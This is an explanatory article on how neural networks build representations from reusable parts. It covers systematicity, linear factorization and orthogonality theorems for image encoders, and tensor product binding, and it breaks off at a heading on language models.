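# How learned representations are built from reusable parts

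## What it means for a representation to be built from parts

A compositional representation of a whole is built by applying a fixed rule to the representations of its parts and their arrangement. English noun phrases work like this: anyone who knows the words "purple" and "walrus" understands "purple walrus" the first time they hear it. A conjunctive code instead gives every combination a separate representation, as if English had an unrelated word for each colour of each animal. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether brains and artificial neural networks use compositional representations or conjunctive codes. The type of representation affects how much a system has to learn and how it handles combinations it has never encountered.

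### Activity as a vector, concepts as directions

An artificial neural network consists of many simple, connected units, or neurons. Each connection has a weight, a number that scales the activity passing along it. A unit adds up the scaled activity it receives and applies a simple function to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Most networks are organized in layers, and for any one input, the activities of a layer's units form a list of numbers called the activation vector. One can picture the activation vector of a 1,000-unit layer as an arrow in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Recordings from a population of biological neurons also give a vector, with one firing rate per neuron.

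A concept is any property or kind of thing that an activation vector can encode, such as "red", "cat" or "subject of the sentence". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) begins with an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Real networks often differ from this ideal, so researchers look for directions instead of single neurons. A concept's direction is a vector that mixes many neurons in fixed proportions, and the further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

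Two calculations measure how much two vectors overlap. The dot product multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use a toy example in which the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8]. Their dot product is 1.20 − 0.54 = 0.66 and their lengths are about 2.02 and 1.90, so the cosine is about 0.17. The angle is roughly 80 degrees, which means the two concepts barely overlap.

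Small overlap between concept vectors matters because the dot product is also used to read a concept's weight from an activation vector. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) describes an idealised activation vector as a weighted sum of concept vectors, each of length 1. The dot product of the activation vector with one concept vector is then approximately that concept's weight, if the concept vectors are nearly at right angles to one another and few concepts are active at once.

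### Counting combinations and counting parts

Suppose a network has to represent six shapes in six colours, which makes 36 combinations. A conjunctive code needs 36 representations, one for each combination, while a compositional code needs 12, one for each colour and one for each shape. In general, *k* concepts that take *n* values each have *n*^*k* combinations but only *nk* parts. For example, five concepts with ten values each make 100,000 combinations out of 50 parts.

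The same arithmetic applies to the amount of training data a learner needs. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, expect that amount to grow linearly with the number of concepts if the learner recombines parts, and exponentially if it does not, as long as every combination is allowed.

Conjunctive codes have real advantages all the same. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, brings them out with examples of coloured shapes that Thorpe devised in 1989. Give each pair of colour and shape its own neuron, and the layer can show a red circle and a blue square at once without confusion. With separate neurons for colours and shapes, the same scene activates red, blue, circle and square, and so does a scene with a blue circle and a red square. (This is one form of the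 binding problem, the problem of recording which part goes with which.)

Conjunctive neurons also let a later neuron respond to any set of items. Olah's example is a neuron that fires for black circles and white triangles, but not for black triangles or white circles. No weighted sum over separate colour and shape neurons can do this. If the neuron fires when its input exceeds a threshold *t*, then firing for both wanted items requires the black and circle weights to sum to more than *t*, and the white and triangle weights to do the same, so all four must sum to more than 2*t*. Staying silent for both unwanted items requires the black and triangle weights to sum to at most *t*, and the white and circle weights to do the same, so all four must also sum to at most 2*t*, which is a contradiction. A compositional code is more compact but gives up some of this freedom, at least until a further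 nonlinear layer rebuilds the combinations.

### Composition and superposition

Researchers call a representation "distributed" when it spreads over several neurons, which can happen in two different ways. In composition, for example, a green square activates a neuron for green and a neuron for square. Superposition stores more concepts than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

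Four colours and four shapes combine to make sixteen items. A conjunctive code with one neuron per item needs sixteen neurons, and a compositional code needs eight. Four on-off neurons are enough if each item gets its own pattern, just as four binary digits can label sixteen numbers. In Thorpe's terms, these codes lie on a scale from "local" to "distributed", with the four-neuron code at the distributed end. Olah argues that this scale is misleading. The four-neuron code treats each coloured shape as an unrelated item, so it is still conjunctive, but with fewer neurons. A weighted sum of its neurons cannot pick out most of the colours or shapes, and the code generally has no pattern for an object in between two others, such as a purple square with rounded corners.

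The two arrangements share the same limited set of patterns. A layer of ten on-off neurons has 2^10 = 1,024 possible patterns. Ten concepts that can each be present or absent independently use all 1,024, so an eleventh would not fit. If only one item ever occurs at a time, the layer can represent 1,024 different items, though reading them back takes a nonlinear step. So there is a trade-off between two benefits that people often credit to distributed representations together, generalising to new cases and storing more concepts than neurons.

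They can still coexist when concepts are sparse, meaning that most are absent most of the time. Many patterns then stand for combinations that rarely occur, so the network can use those patterns to represent more concepts. Thorpe also describes a mixed code of this kind, in which neurons A and B together represent green, and D and E together represent square. Colours share neurons with other colours, and shapes with other shapes, but any colour can still combine with any shape. Interpretability researchers who use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, work on the assumption that real networks use roughly this kind of code.

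### The argument from systematicity

A designer might want parts for the sake of economy. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn gave a reason to think that human minds must have them. They were criticising connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind by neural networks.

Fodor and Pylyshyn start from the observation that any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. They call this property systematicity. A traveller who memorises a phrase book lacks it, because each line can be learned without the others. The traveller could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Systematicity follows if sentences have constituents. If "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases and "loves" can stand between two noun phrases, then a speaker who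 can form one of the four sentences these words allow can form the other three. If each sentence were an unanalysed whole, understanding one would no more imply understanding another than knowing "rabbit" implies knowing "tree".

The same point applies to thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and the obvious explanation is that the two mental representations consist of the same parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend this to animals without language. They doubt that any animal can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but can't learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They acknowledge that this is an empirical question and that they are betting on the answer.

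Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that a network can have systematic abilities but could just as easily lack them. A network might encode "John loves the girl" with three features: John-as-agent, loves, and the-girl-as-patient. If these features are atomic, John-as-agent is no more related to John-as-patient than to having a handle, which leaves unexplained why everyone who has one also has the other. Such an encoding is a conjunctive code for word and position. A network could be built so that its states do have constituents, but Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that it would then merely implement the symbolic theory that connectionists had hoped to replace.

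According to *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026), Paul Smolensky rejected Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion but accepted that systematicity arises almost automatically in a symbolic system and takes considerable ingenuity to achieve in a network. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) reports that other critics replied either that specialised networks can be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed or that people are less systematic than they claimed.

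Symbolic systems can also fail to be systematic. A grammar can allow "Ann" only in the first place of "introduced" and "Bill" and "Claire" only in the other two. Such a system has parts but cannot express that Bill introduced Ann to Claire. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that the restriction makes the grammar more complicated and needs a reason, so symbolic systems are systematic "by default". That seems fair, but it still means that parts make systematicity easy to obtain without guaranteeing it. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa reached the same conclusion.

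### Systematic behaviour and systematic representation

Most attempts to meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge have involved training a network on some combinations and testing it on others. Vegner and colleagues object that these tests measure systematic behaviour, meaning that the network gives correct outputs when parts are recombined. They argue that the original challenge was about systematic representation, meaning that the network's internal states share parts.

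Goodale and Mascarenhas distinguish systematic behaviour from representations built from parts using a language of four sentences: *a*R*a*, *a*R*b*, *b*R*a* and *b*R*b*. A lookup table with four entries handles all of them without error. Its behaviour is perfectly systematic, but it has no separate parts for *a*, *b* or R, and it doesn't explain why a mind with three of the sentences should have the fourth.

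Testing a learner on new combinations can help rule out a lookup table, which has no entry for what it has never stored. How much the test shows depends on how new the combinations are. Hadley distinguished levels of systematicity in 1994. A weakly systematic learner handles new sentences only if each word has already occurred in the same position, while a strongly systematic one also handles words in positions where they never appeared in training. In SCAN, a widely used benchmark, networks translate 20,910 commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into actions. In its random split, even when experimenters withhold 98 percent of the training set, each test command without an "and" still occurs in training about eight times on average. Vegner and colleagues suspect that this split tests at most weak systematicity.

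Even a harder test can sometimes be passed without the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists gave animals a matching task meant to show a grasp of "same" and "different", but later work found that some animals solved it by responding to how much variety a set of items contained. Bastings and colleagues similarly argued in 2018 that simple modelling tricks produce good scores on the SCAN benchmark without structured representations.

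A test of systematicity can also mislead if it uses too few examples. Lake and Baroni reported in 2023 that a network trained on many small artificial languages was "perfectly systematic", and presented this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the example sentences and tried 100 other query strings from the same grammar. The network answered 51 correctly under every assignment of words to colours, 24 under only some assignments, and 25 under none. It could learn a word meaning "repeat *n* times" for *n* from 2 to 8, the range in its training, but not for 1 or 9. These results contradict the claim of perfect systematicity, but nobody has given people the new strings, so how the network compares with humans on them is unknown.

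Failure on unfamiliar combinations does not clearly show that a representation lacks parts. Vegner and colleagues describe a network that got such combinations wrong because it did not use the right underlying variables, even though an observer could decode them from the network. McCoy and colleagues suggest how parts might exist without generalisation. Word2vec, an early method that assigns each word a vector, has been credited with placing "queen" near "king" minus "man" plus "woman". If the training text had never contained "queen", the method would not have learned where to put its vector, and the structure would hold only among the words it had learned.

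Researchers therefore have to look inside the network, usually with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a layer's activities fitted to predict a concept. But a probe can succeed even when the concept is not a part of the representation. Olah points out that the fully conjunctive code for coloured shapes has no part for red, yet a probe for red works perfectly by adding up the neurons for all the red items. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, demonstrate the problem in a simulation with two underlying coordinates. Once an untrained, random network has about 100 features, a probe recovers both coordinates almost perfectly, yet in wide random networks a linear function of the coordinates explains only about 20 percent of the variation in the features. In a network trained to output the coordinates, with a penalty on large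 weights, the figure is 99 percent. A successful probe therefore shows that information about a concept is available. Before calling the concept a part, one would also want evidence that the same component recurs across combinations and that altering it changes the output as expected.

Open questions include how networks and brains combine parts, how an observer can find those parts, when training produces them, and how different tasks reuse them. Others are whether memory stores them as sequences or graphs, and whether they make a system easier for people to interpret.

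## Composition by adding concept vectors

The simplest rule for combining parts is addition. A network that follows this rule has one vector for each value a concept can take, such as red, blue, circle or square, and represents a blue square by the vector for blue plus the vector for square. This property is called linear factorization. The vector for blue is the same in a blue square as in a blue circle, so changing the color from red to blue shifts the activation vector by the same amount and in the same direction for every shape.

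### Word analogies and the linear representation hypothesis

Interest in adding concept vectors grew out of work on words. According to *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (2020), Mikolov and colleagues first observed in 2013 that the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", even though the word vectors had not been trained to produce this analogy. A single gender vector seemed to separate "king" from "queen" and "man" from "woman". *Analogies Explained* (2019) derives the analogy from word statistics. How close the result is to "queen" depends on how well the pair "man" and "queen" paraphrases the pair "king" and "woman", and on statistical dependencies within each pair.

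The evidence is weaker than the famous example suggests. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) reports that the word nearest to the computed vector is almost always one of the words in the question, such as "king" itself. The usual test excludes those words, which hides the problem and means a method can get from "cat" to "cats" just because a plural tends to lie close to its singular. Scores also vary a great deal between tests. Lee, Canby and colleagues note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that GloVe, another set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75 percent of the analogies in one test but under 30 percent in a larger one.

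Despite these objections, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) found that several popular sets of word vectors encode linguistic regularities. *Analogies minus analogy test* separately measures two properties that the standard test mixes up: whether country-to-city offsets all point roughly the same way, even for mismatched pairs such as France and London, and whether correct pairs such as France and Paris share a regular offset of their own.

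In 2022 Elhage and colleagues stated the linear representation hypothesis, the more general idea that networks represent the features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues found 5 papers using the hypothesis's name up to 2022, and 612 by December 2025. They distinguish a strong version, in which every concept has a direction, from a weak version, in which some do. The strong version has counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, so Lee and colleagues want each claim to specify the model, the layer, the concept and the data. The choice of concept alone can decide the result. In a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black pieces from white with 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but "my" pieces from "your" pieces with 99 percent.

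"Linear" also has several meanings in this literature, which *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) distinguishes. Linear separability means only that a linear probe for the concept succeeds. Directional linearity means that changing the concept's value always moves the activation vector in the same direction, though perhaps by different distances. Additive linearity, the only one of these that amounts to linear factorization, means that the activation vector changes by the same vector every time.

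### How a few vectors determine the rest

Suppose a network represents a red circle as (1, 1), a blue circle as (4, 2) and a red square as (0, 4). Going from the red circle to the blue circle adds (3, 1). If the representation is additive, going from the red square to the blue square adds the same vector, so the blue square must be at (3, 5), whereas a conjunctive code could put it anywhere.

In general, let *z*₀₀ be the vector for the red circle, *z*₁₀ the blue circle, *z*₀₁ the red square and *z*₁₁ the blue square. The red circle and the blue square together contain red, blue, circle and square once each, and so do the blue circle and the red square. If each vector is a sum of its parts, then

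*z*₀₀ + *z*₁₁ = *z*₀₁ + *z*₁₀,

which means that the four points are the corners of a parallelogram. Conversely, any four vectors that satisfy the equation factorize. One can use *z*₀₀ as the vector for red, *z*₁₀ for blue, zero for circle and *z*₀₁ − *z*₀₀ for square, and all four sums come out right.

The same reasoning works for *k* concepts with two values each. We choose one combination as an anchor and subtract its vector from the vectors of the *k* combinations that differ from it in exactly one concept. This gives *k* difference vectors, one for each concept. The vector for any other combination is the anchor's vector plus the difference vectors for the concepts that have changed. With ten concepts, 11 vectors therefore determine all 1,024.

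If each of the *k* concepts has *n* values, the number of vectors needed is 1 + *k*(*n* − 1). The earlier example of five concepts with ten values each needs 46 vectors, four fewer than its 50 parts. Fewer are needed because the part vectors are not unique. Adding the same vector to every colour vector and subtracting it from every shape vector leaves all the sums unchanged.

None of this shows that a network's representations are additive. The 11 vectors determine the other 1,013 only if we assume addition, and without that assumption the others could be arranged in any way. A stronger argument would show that a network must use addition to handle new combinations correctly.

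### Why reliable generalization could require addition

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) make such an argument in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They describe the world as a concept space, a grid with one cell for every combination of concept values. An encoder turns an image of each combination into an activation vector, and a linear readout (a set of weighted sums) identifies the value of each concept from that vector. In CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the readout can come from text. For example, the vector for "a photo of a cat" supplies the weights for recognizing cats.

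The encoder stays fixed while the readout learns from a subset of the grid. Uselis and colleagues specify which subsets count as valid training sets and impose three conditions. Divisibility requires that, for every combination in the grid, some activation vector would make the readout give the corresponding answers. Transferability requires a readout trained on any valid set to classify every combination in the grid correctly. Stability requires readouts trained on different valid sets to assign the same probabilities to the answers for every input. Transferability implies divisibility, but stability is a substantial additional requirement.

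Their main theorem applies to two-valued concepts under either of two rules for which training sets are valid. Under the first, every set of 2^(*k*−1) + 1 combinations is valid, which is just over half the grid. Under the second, a valid set consists of an anchor combination and the *k* combinations that differ from it in one concept. For ten concepts, these sets contain 513 and 11 combinations. The theorem also assumes training by gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce a loss, and a cross-entropy loss, which penalizes low probabilities for correct answers. Under these assumptions, an encoder that meets all three conditions must have a linear factorization, and the difference vectors of separate concepts must be orthogonal (at right angles to each other).

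The proof starts from a known result about gradient descent. When a straight boundary can separate two groups of training points, long training with cross-entropy turns the readout toward the boundary with the widest gap between the groups. The readout's weight vector *w* then points along the shortest line between the groups, where each group includes all weighted averages of its points. *w* can be scaled so that the points at the edges of the gap score exactly +1 or −1.

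One valid set has a small red circle as its anchor, along with a small blue circle, a small red square and a large red circle. The small blue circle is the only blue image, so it must lie at the edge of the gap and score +1 for colour. With other choices of anchor, every combination in the grid is the only image of its colour in some valid set. By stability, the readout is the same for all these sets, so every blue image scores +1 and every red image −1, whatever its shape and size.

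The last step is to show that changing colour always adds the same vector. The shortest line from the small blue circle to the red group might end at a mixture of the three red images. Uselis and colleagues compare this line with the shortest line for the training set anchored at the small blue circle, where the small red circle is the only red image. Both sets give the same *w*, so the two lines have equal lengths and opposite directions. Applying the shape readout to both lines shows that the red square's share in one mixture and the blue square's share in the other add up to zero. Shares cannot be negative, so both are zero, and the same argument applies to size. The shortest line therefore runs between the small blue circle and the small red circle. The step from red to blue is a fixed multiple of *w* in every context, which gives linear factorization.

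The shape difference is orthogonal to the colour difference. Changing the shape does not alter the colour score, so the shape difference must be orthogonal to the colour readout's *w*, which points along the colour difference.

The earlier example shows why right angles matter. Its colour difference, (3, 1), and shape difference, (−1, 3), have a dot product of zero. Suppose the shape difference were (1, 3) instead, putting the red square at (2, 4) and the blue square at (5, 5). The code is still additive. A readout trained on the two circles and the red square classifies the missing blue square correctly. But if it is trained on the two circles and the blue square, the widest-gap boundary has *w* = (0.6, 0.2) and an offset of −1.8. The red square then scores 1.2 + 0.8 − 1.8 = 0.2, so the readout misclassifies it as blue. In the original layout, training on the same three objects gives the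 red square a score of −1, which correctly classifies it as red.

Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse for two-valued concepts. If the differences are orthogonal, then by Pythagoras's theorem a red point and a blue point are farther apart when they also differ in shape or size, so the closest red and blue points include pairs that differ only in colour. One such pair is enough to give the readout its correct direction, and every valid training set contains one for each concept. Anchored sets contain these pairs by construction. For the larger sets, the grid splits into 2^(*k*−1) pairs that differ only in colour, so a set with one more member than that must include both members of some pair.

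The number of concepts also puts a lower limit on the number of dimensions. Each two-valued concept needs one flat boundary, and the boundaries for *k* concepts must together divide the space into at least 2^*k* regions. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, which is too few for the eight combinations of three concepts. In general, *k* concepts need at least *k* dimensions. Giving a concept more than two values doesn't raise this limit, because the values can lie in order along one axis. The limit applies when all combinations have to be readable, so it does not contradict superposition, which relies on most concepts being absent.

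A stricter readout, in which every score must be one of two numbers (one for a match and one for a mismatch), raises the minimum to 1 + *k*(*n* − 1) dimensions. For five concepts with ten values each, that is 46 dimensions instead of 5.

### How closely image encoders fit the theory

Uselis and colleagues measured factorization in three families of pretrained encoders. CLIP and SigLIP learn from images paired with text, while DINO learns from images alone. The main tests used three datasets whose images vary systematically. PUG-Animal has 39,168 images of animals in different settings, dSprites has 180,000 images of simple shapes, and MPI3D has 64,800 images of objects that vary in properties such as colour, shape and position.

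They first discarded directions that the readouts did not use and rescaled the others to equal variance (whitening). To estimate the vector for a value such as "red", they subtracted the overall average from every activation vector and averaged the results for all the red images. For each image, they added up the estimated vectors for its values, then measured how much of the variation between images these sums explained. The resulting R² is 1 for a perfect linear factorization.

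The encoders scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and all scored above a random baseline, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.42 depending on the dataset. The part that the sums left unexplained was spread over many directions, with no sign of a single missing component.

A score of about one half could mean that every concept is partly additive, or that some directions are additive and others are not. In a toy example from the same study, the activation vectors carried no information about one of two concepts, yet R² was 0.991 because the other concept accounted for almost all the variation. Whitening lowered R² to 0.564, which is still within the range for real encoders.

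Training seems to make the vectors for different concepts more orthogonal. For two values of the same concept, the average absolute cosine was about 0.53 to 0.55. Across concepts it was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in a randomly initialized encoder. Small cosines alone would be weak evidence that training separates concepts because, as Lee and colleagues point out, even random vectors are nearly orthogonal in high-dimensional spaces. In 768 dimensions, the width of several of the encoders, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03, so the trained encoders' concepts still overlap more than random directions would.

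Uselis and colleagues then tested whether factorization correlates with accuracy on new combinations. They trained linear readouts on 10 percent of the combinations and tested them on a different 10 percent. On all three datasets, encoders with higher R² tended to be more accurate, and the randomly initialized encoder scored low on both measures. The positive relation held for training shares from 0.1 to 99.9 percent, though it flattened where accuracy approached its ceiling, especially on dSprites and MPI3D.

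This agrees with the theory but does not show that factorization causes the accuracy. A better encoder might score higher on both for another reason, such as more varied training data. The two measures also overlap, because R² is computed only over the directions used by the readouts whose accuracy is being tested. A more direct test would change how additive an encoder is while keeping everything else the same.

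Each of these scores also comes from a single dataset, whose images look broadly alike. Sonthalia and colleagues tested whether a concept keeps the same direction across very different kinds of image. The number three, for example, can appear as a handwritten digit, three raised fingers, three dots or three spheres. Within each kind, they paired images showing the number two with the most similar images showing the number three, and checked whether the differences between the paired vectors pointed the same way. They then compared these directions across kinds.

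Across 46 encoders, the direction from two to three was detectable within every kind of image, but it carried over to another kind in only 46.9 percent of the comparisons. The direction from ancient to modern carried over in 81.7 percent, and the direction from dry to wet in 18.3 percent. Many encoders therefore have several local directions for what people would call one concept. "Three among digits" and "three among fingers" are partly separate, as in a conjunctive code. Encoders whose directions were more consistent within each kind of image also tended to be more consistent across kinds. In one SigLIP model, the average cosine was 0.65 to 0.86 within kinds and 0.17 to 0.54 across them. In one supervised model, it was 0.45 to 0.59 within kinds and never above 0.05 across them in the comparisons that exceeded chance.

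### How much depends on the assumptions

The claim of "requires" in the title of Uselis and colleagues' paper depends heavily on stability. They show this with artificial layouts in which linear readouts classify every combination perfectly but R² is as low as 0.32. A point can move without causing an error as long as it stays on the correct side of every boundary, and most such movements break the parallelograms. Classifying every combination correctly therefore does not imply linear factorization. The theorem needs readouts from all valid training sets to agree exactly, which Uselis and colleagues call an idealization.

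Approximate stability is still useful in practice, because without it boundaries can pass arbitrarily close to the data, and retraining on a slightly different sample can change the answers. But the theorem does not establish how much factorization an encoder needs if its readouts agree only approximately. The trend flattens near the accuracy ceiling, which suggests that partial factorization may often be enough, at least for images as simple as those in dSprites.

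The other assumptions narrow the result further. A sufficiently flexible nonlinear readout could memorize which vector belongs to which combination, so the encoder would need no additive structure. The theory can cover a nonlinear network by treating everything before its last linear layer as the encoder, but then it only describes the representation at that layer. The result also depends on gradient descent on cross-entropy, which leads to the boundary with the widest gap; another training rule could lead to a different boundary. Even if the additive vectors are not at right angles, one could in principle recover the parts and construct a correct readout, but standard training may not find it.

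The theorem also assumes a fixed encoder with many readouts trained on top of it. In practice, developers train an encoder once, on one dataset, and the theorem does not show that this produces an additive code. Uselis and colleagues optimized activation vectors and readouts together from random starting points, with up to ten concepts and 96 values per concept. R² was at least 0.7 in most settings, and concepts became more orthogonal as their number grew. This suggests that common losses favour addition, but the vectors could each be adjusted independently, whereas a real encoder has to compute them from images.

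The best-supported conclusion is therefore that, if people want linear readouts to stay correct and unchanged whichever valid training set they use, orthogonal sums are the arrangement that achieves this. Existing image encoders approximate this arrangement, much more closely within one kind of image than across kinds.

### What a sum cannot express

Even a perfect linear factorization can lose information about structure. If a sentence's vector is the sum of its word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same representation, because the order of the terms does not affect a sum. No readout can then recover who is chasing whom.

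This is the binding problem again, and it affects images too. Uselis and colleagues introduce their subject with two pictures, one of a cat on a person and one of a person on a cat. If the only concepts are "cat" and "person", adding the concept vectors gives the same sum for both pictures. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their concept space does not capture which attributes belong to which objects or how objects are arranged.

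One remedy is to define concepts that include a position, such as "cats as chasers" and "cats as chased", so that the two sentences have different sums. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, object that this needs many concepts and does not capture how they are related. Fodor and Pylyshyn found the same fault with John-as-agent.

Successful analogies do not show whether a network has this fault. Zhang and McCoy trained small networks to copy or reverse sequences of six digits, a task that depends on order. They took the vector for one sequence, subtracted the vector for a second and added the vector for a third. In a shortened example, 2 1 7 minus 3 1 0 plus 3 5 0 should give 2 5 7, because the second and third sequences differ only in the middle digit, which changes from 1 to 5. The vector nearest the result was the correct one 99.2 percent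 of the time, even though the comparison set included the sequences used in the analogy.

The networks therefore add vectors that each represent an item in a position. The result would be the same whether each pair of digit and position had its own unrelated vector or one built from reusable digit and position vectors. Zhang and McCoy propose the second, using tensor products, which multiply each item's vector by the vector for its position before adding the results.

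## Binding parts to roles

To tell "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", a network has to pair each part, or filler, with its position, or role. The pairing must be reversible so that later layers can recover what fills each role. Writing on this binding problem in the brain goes back at least to a 1981 report by Christoph von der Malsburg. Paul Smolensky, who also answered Fodor and Pylyshyn, proposed tensor product representations for neural networks in 1987 and described them at length in 1990.

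### Multiplying fillers by roles

Let "cats" be (1, 0) and "dogs" (0, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). The tensor product multiplies every entry of the filler by every entry of the role. The results form a matrix with one row for each filler entry and one column for each role entry. Written row by row, cats as subject is [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and dogs as object is [[0, 0], [0, 1]]. If we leave out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, and add up the pairings, we get

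cats chase dogs = [[1, 0], [0, 1]]

dogs chase cats = [[0, 1], [1, 0]].

Multiplying a matrix by a role vector recovers the filler of that role, a step called unbinding. The first matrix times the subject vector (1, 0) gives (1, 0), the vector for "cats". The second matrix times the same subject vector gives (0, 1), the vector for "dogs".

This works neatly because the two role vectors are at right angles. Suppose the object role were (1, 1) instead. "Cats chase dogs" would become [[1, 0], [1, 1]], and multiplying by the subject vector would give (1, 1), a mixture of both animals. Multiplying by (1, −1) would still give (1, 0), the vector for cats, because (1, −1) has a dot product of 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Such an unbinding vector exists for every role as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others.

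In the example, each entry of the matrix stands for one pairing, such as cats-as-subject. The scheme resembles the conjunctive code that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized in this respect, but it derives the pairings for a new word from that word's vector. If "lions" is (0.8, 0.6), then lions as subject is [[0.8, 0], [0.6, 0]] and lions as object is [[0, 0.8], [0, 0.6]], with nothing further to learn. The dot product of two pairings is the dot product of their fillers times the dot product of their roles, so lions resemble cats to the same degree as subjects and as objects. A code with an unrelated vector for each pairing has no such regularity.

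The price is size. A filler vector with 1,000 entries and a role vector with 1,000 entries make a matrix with a million, and binding that matrix to a further role, as in a clause inside a clause, multiplies the size again. An activation vector is much smaller and does not come in rows and columns. McCoy and colleagues therefore use a more flexible form,

W(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*,

where *f*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ are the fillers and roles, ⊗ is the tensor product, W is a matrix of weights that turns the sum into a vector of the required length, and *b* is a constant vector. W can also rotate and stretch the space. Two codes that differ only in this way hold the same structure, much as heights in metres and in feet are the same heights.

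### Cheaper ways to bind

Vector symbolic architectures are a family of binding schemes that keep the vectors short. One of these, holographic reduced representations, compresses the matrix by circular convolution, which adds up its entries along diagonals that wrap around the edges. In the two-by-two example, "cats chase dogs" becomes (2, 0) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (0, 2), so two numbers are enough to tell them apart. But "cats chase cats" and "dogs chase dogs" both become (1, 1). Compression causes collisions like this, though with long random vectors they add only a little noise, and the fillers can still be read back approximately.

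Wattenberg and Viégas describe two other schemes that keep the original vector length. Additive matrix binding represents the ordered pair (*x*, *y*) as A*x* + B*y*, where A and B are fixed matrices. If A and B are random rotations, the vectors they produce are nearly at right angles, so a dot product can read each item back from its own slot. Applying the same matrices repeatedly can encode a tree without lengthening the vector, though the noise grows with every item. Binary schemes use very long strings of zeros and ones. They shuffle the entries of *y* in a fixed way, compare the result with *x*, and write 1 wherever the two differ. Anyone who has the combined string and one of the original strings can then work out the other.

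These schemes are related. If the two roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), W consists of one block of weights for each role, and the general formula reduces to A*x* + B*y*. McCoy and colleagues report that all the major vector symbolic architectures are special cases of the general formula, so a network that fits it might be using any of them. They accept this because their hypothesis concerns what the schemes share, which is multiplying fillers by roles and adding the results.

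In 2024, it was unclear whether ordinary networks bind parts to roles in any such way. Wattenberg and Viégas cited a study of CLIP with largely negative results and some positive signs in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. They thought matrix binding was the most plausible mechanism for transformers, the architecture of most language models. A transformer computes a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer. Its attention step multiplies information from other tokens by learned matrices and adds the result to the current token's vector, which is close to what additive matrix binding requires. But the learned matrices are not guaranteed to separate the slots as well as random rotations do.

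### Fitting tensor products to small networks

McCoy and colleagues tested the idea with a method called DISCOVER. They start with a trained network whose encoder turns an input into a vector and whose decoder turns that vector into an output. They specify the fillers and roles in each input, then fit the formula to the encoder's vectors by adjusting the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and *b* to minimize the squared error. Finally, they give the original decoder the formula's vectors instead of the encoder's. The share of outputs that are entirely correct is the approximation accuracy.

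The first networks McCoy and colleagues studied copied, reversed or interleaved lists of one to six letters. Each choice of roles is a hypothesis about how a network keeps track of order, and they compared five such choices. In the list Q M Z C, the role of M could be "second", "third from last", both of these together (a bidirectional role), "between Q and Z" (a Wickelrole, after the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren), or "present", which ignores order.

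For recurrent networks trained to reverse lists, bidirectional roles gave an approximation accuracy of at least 99.98 percent in all ten training runs. Roles that count from the right did nearly as well, and roles that count from the left did poorly, which makes sense because the output starts with the last item. McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four architectures and three tasks. Mean accuracy with bidirectional roles was above 99 percent in eleven of the twelve combinations. It was 97.3 percent for a transformer that had to compress the whole list into one vector before reversing it.

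More roles did not simply mean a better fit, which matters because a formula with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost anything. The 729 Wickelroles, one for each pair of neighbours, did worse in every case than the 21 bidirectional roles. Roles that ignored order failed throughout, as they should, since the networks needed order to do these tasks. The same orderless roles fitted reasonably well when McCoy and colleagues trained networks to put letters in alphabetical order, which makes the original order irrelevant.

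A good fit can still make a network seem to represent more than it does. If a network kept only left-to-right positions, bidirectional roles would fit it perfectly, because the formula could learn to ignore the right-to-left half. Finding out exactly which roles a network uses would require simplifying the formula until it no longer fit. McCoy and colleagues did not do this, since they wanted to know whether any tensor product fits. They also chose the roles by hand, because they were studying how networks represent structure and had picked tasks in which the structure was fairly clear. Soulos and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that a version of the method can learn the roles itself.

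### Sentences in language models

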